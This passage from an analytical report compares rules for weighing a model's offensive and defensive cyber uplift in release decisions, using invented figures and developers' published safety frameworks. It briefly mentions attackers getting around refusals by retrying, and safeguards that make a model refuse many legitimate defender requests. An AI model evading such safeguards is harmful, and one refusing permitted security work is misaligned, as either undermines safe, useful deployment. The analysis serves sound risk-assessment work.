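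Permanent availability also helps defenders. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model doesn't lose it when a government restricts access or the developer goes out of business. But a long-term contract or a second supplier could give defenders some of the same protection against losing access, without giving attackers a copy.

How much harm an irreversible release adds depends on when attackers would otherwise have had something equivalent. Pilz and colleagues report that the cost of training an image classifier to a given accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. If cheaper training would let attackers build an equally dangerous model in 18 months, publishing one today gives them an extra 18 months of use. At £2 billion a year in expected harm, the release adds £3 billion, far less than if nobody else would ever have built such a model. It might also deprive vaccine makers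 of the 18 months they needed to prepare.

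## Rules for combining offensive and defensive uplift in a release decision

Two assessors can agree on how much a model helps attackers and defenders and still disagree about releasing it, because they combine their estimates by different rules. Some rules subtract one test score from the other, while others ignore defense.

Suppose a model that finds and exploits software flaws scores 40 points for offensive uplift and 50 for defensive uplift. If nothing were lost between the test and the real world, each offensive point would add £100 million a year to ordinary losses from cyberattacks, and each defensive point would remove the same amount. In practice, both sides lose some of the effect at each step. The shares below are invented.

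| Share of the effect that survives | Defenders | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | 80% | 50% (safeguards stop the rest) |
| Use of the model | 50% | 75% |
| Results in real systems | 80% (fixes installed in time) | 50% (attacks that beat live defenses) |
| Change in total harm | 75% (prevented attacks that don't move elsewhere) | 80% (attacks that don't replace other attacks) |
| All four steps together | 24% | 15% |

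Releasing the model also adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack costing £2 trillion. That adds an average of £200 million a year to the ordinary losses.

### Six rules and their verdicts

The subtraction rule is symmetric crediting in its plainest form. With O and D again standing for measured offensive and defensive uplift, the developer releases the model if

O − D < 0

The discount rule reduces the defensive score before subtracting it. The developer releases the model if

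O − kD < 0

where k is the share of defensive uplift that survives access, uptake, installation and displacement, here 24%.

The expected-loss rule compares losses with and without the release. The change in annual losses is

ΔL = v(jO − kD) + qC

where v is the value of a point, j is the share of offensive uplift that survives its own steps, q is the added chance of a catastrophe and C is its cost. The developer releases the model if ΔL is negative.

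Under the threshold rule, the developer ignores defensive uplift and releases the model only if the offensive uplift that gets past the safeguards is below a fixed level, here 15 points.

A catastrophe veto blocks the release if q is above a limit, here 1 in 100,000 a year, however large the benefits. If the model passes, the developer still needs another rule to decide whether to release it.

Under the staged-access rule, defensive benefits count only after someone has observed them. The developer starts with a small group of vetted defenders if the expected harm from this stage is below a limit, here £100 million a year. It gives more people access only if the observed benefits justify it. Suppose the first stage causes 5% of the harm of a full release, because a few users misuse the model or give others access.

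| Rule | Calculation | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 40 − 50 = −10 | Release | How offensive points convert into defensive ones |
| Discount | 40 − 12 = +28 | Refuse | Discounting defense but not offense |
| Expected loss | £600m + £200m − £1,200m = −£400m | Release | Defenders' uptake and the chance of catastrophe |
| Threshold | 20 points, above 15 | Refuse | The strength of the safeguards and the level chosen |
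| Catastrophe veto | 1 in 10,000, above 1 in 100,000 | Refuse | The limit chosen |
| Staged access | £40m, below £100m | Limited release | How much harm the first stage carries |

So the same inputs lead to release under two rules, no release under three and a limited release under one. A developer that can choose its rule after seeing the scores could justify any of these decisions.

### Changing the inputs

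The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time, assuming that safeguards reduce the chance of catastrophe in the same proportion as they reduce attackers' access.

| Change | Subtraction | Discount | Expected loss | Threshold | Veto | Staged access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Release | Refuse | Release | Refuse | Refuse | Limited |
| Each offensive point does 50% more harm | Refuse | Refuse | Release | Refuse | Refuse | Limited |
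| Defenders' uptake is 20%, not 50% | Release | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Limited |
| Safeguards stop 80% of attackers' access, not 50% | Release | Refuse | Release | Release | Refuse | Limited |
| Safeguards stop none of it | Release | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Limited |
| Chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 | Release | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000,000 | Release | Refuse | Release | Refuse | Release | Limited |

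(In the last row, the model passes the veto and the expected-loss rule then favors release.)

The discount rule gives the same verdict in every test and subtraction changes its verdict only once, but this doesn't show that either is reliable. A rule can give the same verdict every time simply because it leaves out whatever the test changes. Subtraction leaves out whether defenders use the model, and the discount rule leaves out whether the safeguards work.

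The expected-loss verdict changes in three of the six cases because it depends on all these inputs. It switches to refusal if defenders' uptake falls below a third, if the chance of catastrophe rises above 3 in 10,000, or if the safeguards stop less than a quarter of attackers' access. Smaller errors can also change the verdict in combination. Either 40% uptake or a 2 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe alone leaves the verdict at release, but with both, the model adds £1 billion of expected losses and averts only £960 million.

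The limited release is still justified under every change to the estimates except the one that makes catastrophe ten times as likely. This is a better reason for confidence, because the verdict does depend on the attackers' side of the estimate. It doesn't yet show whether a full release should follow.

### Why offense needs its own discounts

The discount rule compares a laboratory score for offense with an estimate of real benefits for defense. Attackers lose part of their measured uplift too. Some can't get past the safeguards, some lack the skill to use the model, and some use it for attacks they would have carried out anyway with other tools. If the rule also discounted offense for these losses, the hypothetical model would add 6 points of offense and 12 of defense, and the decision would change to release.

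Tests can also exaggerate how well attacks work. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, points out that simulated networks often have no defenders. In hacking puzzles, testers tell the model exactly what to look for, and it may have seen published solutions during training. An assessor who lowers the defense score for slow patching but doesn't lower the offense score for these reasons makes the model look more dangerous than the evidence shows.

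But offensive uplift can also turn out larger than the test suggested. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the ability found in a single round of testing as a minimum, because better tools and techniques may later get more out of the model. If attackers used them to double the hypothetical model's offensive effect, ordinary losses would rise by £1.2 billion instead of £600 million, and the expected-loss rule would favor refusal. So the range of adjustments to offense needs to include values above 100%.

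An assessor who wants to be cautious can show this more clearly by requiring a margin than by leaving offense undiscounted. The assessor would estimate both sides as accurately as possible, then release the model only if it reduced expected losses by at least a set amount, such as £300 million. Others could then see how much of the decision comes from caution and argue about whether the margin is too large.

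Discounting both sides makes double counting easier. Suppose live defenses would stop 40% of attacks without the new model and 50% with it. If the assessor discounts offense by 50% and also counts the improvement as a defensive benefit, the additional blocked attacks are counted twice. The assessor should instead discount offense by 40%, which raises the estimate of ordinary losses from £600 million to £720 million.

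Double counting can also occur within the defensive estimate. If the 50% for uptake already counts only organizations that installed the fixes, multiplying by another 80% for installation wrongly reduces defensive uplift from 15 points to 12. Multiplying averages causes a related error. If the half of organizations that use the model are also the half that install fixes promptly, the share doing both is 50%, but multiplying the two averages gives 25%. The assessor needs to know what share of the model's users install fixes promptly, rather than what share of all organizations do.

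Even without these mistakes, an assessor can choose the factors to fit a conclusion. Raising each of the four defensive factors by ten percentage points increases realized defensive uplift from 12 points to about 21, and lowering each by ten reduces it to about 6. The expected-loss rule favors release in the first case and refusal in the second. Few people would notice a ten-point difference in any single factor. A developer could guard against this by having someone outside the project set the factors before anyone sees the test scores.

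### What developers' frameworks do with defensive benefits

The main developers' published frameworks for managing severe risks come closest to the threshold rule. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most of its members' cyber thresholds depend on whether a model gives people with little expertise significant help with sophisticated attacks, or can carry out whole attacks by itself. The Forum says that developers must also weigh the benefits to defenders, but its account of thresholds and safeguards contains no rule for doing so. Developers also have to judge what counts as "significant" help.

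OpenAI uses its framework as its public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and to comply with a California law. The framework sorts models into three tiers of offensive cyber ability. A model in the top tier can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. If the risk remaining after safeguards is unacceptable, judged by the scale and probability of harm, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model until further safeguards reduce the risk. Neither the tiers nor this test for deployment mentions benefits to defenders.

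OpenAI applies a similar threshold in a separate document, its Preparedness Framework. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the framework's critical level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. The definition of that level covers only attacks. The rule may change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August.

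Benefits to defenders have more influence on who gets access to OpenAI's models. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that only vetted security companies and researchers can use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model OpenAI made more permissive for authorized security work. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI argues against both releasing such abilities without restrictions and limiting them to a few selected organizations. This approach resembles the staged-access rule, except that OpenAI expects wider access to bring benefits instead of waiting to observe them.

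Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also begins with a threshold, which a model reaches if its help with high-impact cyberattacks would cause "additional expected harm at severe scale." This resembles the expected-loss rule, but it is unclear from the definition whether to subtract the harm that defenders avert, so two assessors could apply it differently. Google can still release a model above the threshold if safeguards bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The factors it considers include how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model, what other public models can do and how often people have misused similar models.

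Google's framework considers defense more directly when deciding how to protect a model's weights from theft. Google argues that automated cyber defense and society's ability to adapt probably make stricter security unnecessary for models that reach its cyber threshold. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, it says stolen weights could do great damage, partly because defenses are hard to build. Yet it recommends the same security level for both, because the people who would gain most from help with such weapons are unlikely to be able to steal the weights. Google also allows weaker security if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks, but it gives no formula for that comparison.

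Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* gives defenders the clearest role. Meta first checks whether a model could substantially contribute to a catastrophic attack. If the model reaches Meta's threshold for cyber abilities that both sides can use, Meta promises to study, before approving it, how it would affect attackers and defenders, given their actual motivation, funding and skill. Meta will also consider giving the model first to defenders such as major software providers and widely used open-source projects. But a high-risk model can be released only after safeguards reduce its risk to moderate or lower, and Meta doesn't explain how a favorable result for defenders would affect that requirement.

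An earlier version of Meta's framework took defenders' speed into account in one of its thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum records that, as of January 2026, Meta's definition covered AI that could find and exploit critical flaws "before defenders can find and patch them." Under that wording, faster defenders could keep a model below the threshold. Meta has since dropped the phrase and now asks whether the attacks would cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. Faster patching could still reduce that harm, but the definition no longer depends directly on whether attackers exploit flaws before defenders patch them.

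### Marginal risk and the baseline

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what is already possible. Its size depends on the baseline, meaning the tools the assessor assumes people would have without the model.

Suppose the hypothetical model's scores of 40 for attackers and 50 for defenders measure uplift over having no AI. If a rival's public model already gives attackers 32 points and defenders 44, the new model adds only 8 points of offense and 6 of defense.

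| Baseline | Offense | Defense | Subtraction | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 50 | Release | Refuse |
| The rival's public model | 8 | 6 | Refuse | Release |
| The rival's model for offense, no AI for defense | 8 | 50 | Release | Release |

Changing the baseline reverses both verdicts, in opposite directions. The threshold rule now favors release because even without safeguards the model adds fewer than 15 points. The last row is a mistake that makes a model look much safer than it is. If attackers could have used the rival's model anyway, so could defenders, unless they had less access to it.

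Developers measure uplift against different baselines. For known biological and chemical threats, OpenAI compares a model's help with that of tools available in 2021. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) reports that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to assess models before safeguards, while Microsoft compared models with currently available tools, including those with public weights. Amazon also used existing tools and public research as its baseline. These were the companies' positions in June 2025, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

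Google compares a model with having no generative AI when deciding whether the model has reached a threshold, but considers other public models when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If a rival's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. The comparison has to include safeguards because a rival model that scores well on tests is still much less useful to attackers if it refuses to help them.

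In 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta asked whether a model let people do something they couldn't already do with existing tools, including other frontier models. Meta now compares the outcome with what people could do without general-purpose AI. A harm that a rival's model had already made possible could therefore count as new, though it wouldn't have under the 2025 test.

A baseline that moves with each release can allow what the Forum calls "risk creep." Suppose five models appear in turn, each giving attackers 8 points more uplift than the one before. None exceeds the threshold of 15, but together they give attackers 40 points. With a fixed baseline, the second model would exceed the threshold, at 16 points. A moving baseline can also let a careless developer raise the baseline for everyone by releasing a dangerous model.

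The argument for a moving baseline is that if the other four models are already public, withholding the fifth can prevent only the last 8 points of harm. The first 32 points remain, and the developer gives up all of the fifth model's benefits. The Frontier Model Forum adds that one company may find it hard to keep a fixed standard if its competitors don't.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes conditions meant to limit risk creep. As the Forum describes it, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer has released a similarly capable model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and keep stronger safeguards than the competitor. These conditions don't stop small increases in risk from adding up over several releases, since each could be too small to count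 as meaningful. An assessor can report both the marginal figure, to judge what this release changes, and the fixed one, to track how much attackers have gained in total.

### The costs of thresholds and vetoes

The threshold rule treats two models the same if they help attackers equally, even if one would prevent thousands of deaths and the other none. In the worked example, refusing the release gives up an expected saving of £400 million a year. A developer may accept this loss because estimates of defensive benefit are easy to inflate, while the result of a fixed test for offensive uplift is harder to dispute. The developer may also hope to recover much of the benefit through restricted access.

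Stronger safeguards can get a model below the threshold, but they may also stop defenders from using it. Suppose new safeguards stop 80% of attackers' access instead of 50%, but also reduce defenders' access from 80% to 40% because the model refuses many legitimate requests. The model now passes the threshold. It adds £320 million of expected losses and averts £600 million, so its net benefit falls from £400 million to £280 million. The rule therefore lets the developer release this version but not the earlier one, which had a higher net benefit.

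Meta acknowledges that offensive and defensive requests are hard to separate, and plans to offer such abilities to trusted customers where appropriate. That could stop more attackers while keeping access high for defenders, but only those who qualify. A rule that considered defense would require measuring how often safeguards block attackers and how often they block defenders.

How well safeguards work also depends on what attackers do when a model refuses. For models above its moderate risk level, Meta's example of an acceptable biology standard is that the model refuses or answers safely on at least 80% of a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% when testers use typical methods of getting around the safeguards. A developer shouldn't treat such a figure as the share of attackers stopped. If each request had an independent 80% chance of being refused, an attacker who asked ten times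 would have an 89% chance of getting at least one answer, unless the developer noticed the attempts and closed the account.

A catastrophe veto can prevent a serious mistake that the expected-loss rule allows. Suppose a model would avert £10 billion a year in ordinary losses but add a 1 in 250 annual chance of the £2 trillion attack. The expected cost of the attack is £8 billion a year, so even with £600 million in other added losses, the release reduces expected losses. If that added risk lasted a century, the chance of at least one such attack would be about one in three. An assessor could reasonably reject that trade, especially if society couldn't recover.

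But a veto depends on a very small probability and on a limit that somebody has to choose. In the worked example, raising the limit from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 lets the model pass. Applying the limit to each model separately also lets the total risk build up. Twenty models that each add a 1 in 200,000 chance would all pass, though together they would add a 1 in 10,000 chance.

The developer must also decide whether the veto should take defensive gains into account. Suppose the model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe but helps defenders reduce an existing chance from 5 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. The total chance falls from 5 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000. A veto that counts only the added chance would block this release even though it makes catastrophe less likely, while a veto based on the total would allow it. But using the total means relying on a defensive benefit that may be impossible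 to verify in advance.

### When observed credit arrives too late

Staged access replaces some of these guesses with evidence, but people lose benefits while the developer gathers it. Suppose the vetted defenders provide a quarter of the model's total defensive benefit. The first stage then averts £300 million of harm a year and adds £40 million. Its net benefit is £260 million, compared with £400 million for a full release, so waiting a year costs £140 million. Some benefits also take much longer than a year to appear.

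Applied strictly, the rule would also prevent the developer from ever expanding access, since nobody can observe the benefit to the next group before that group has the model. The developer has to extrapolate. It should expand access if

m × B > H

where B is the benefit observed so far, H is the harm that expansion would add, and m is the further benefit expected for each pound of benefit already observed. Here B is £300 million and H is £760 million, so m must be above about 2.5. The true figure in the example is 3, because the remaining defenders would provide another £900 million. But if the developer underestimated m at 2, it would keep access limited. If it assumed 3 when small organizations could achieve only 2, it would expand too far.

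The developer's choice of first users therefore affects what it learns, since large technology companies provide little evidence about clinics and schools. The Frontier Model Forum warns that smaller organizations may lack the resources for strict vetting, while attackers can fake credentials and employees of legitimate organizations can misuse their access. Including a few small organizations through a trusted security provider would give the developer a better estimate of m without fully vetting each one.

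The developer should sometimes keep access limited even after the benefits are clear. Vetted defenders who make widely used software might provide well over a quarter of the total benefit. Once their share exceeds about 37%, limited access reduces expected losses more than a full release does, because attackers gain almost nothing and most users still receive the fixes.
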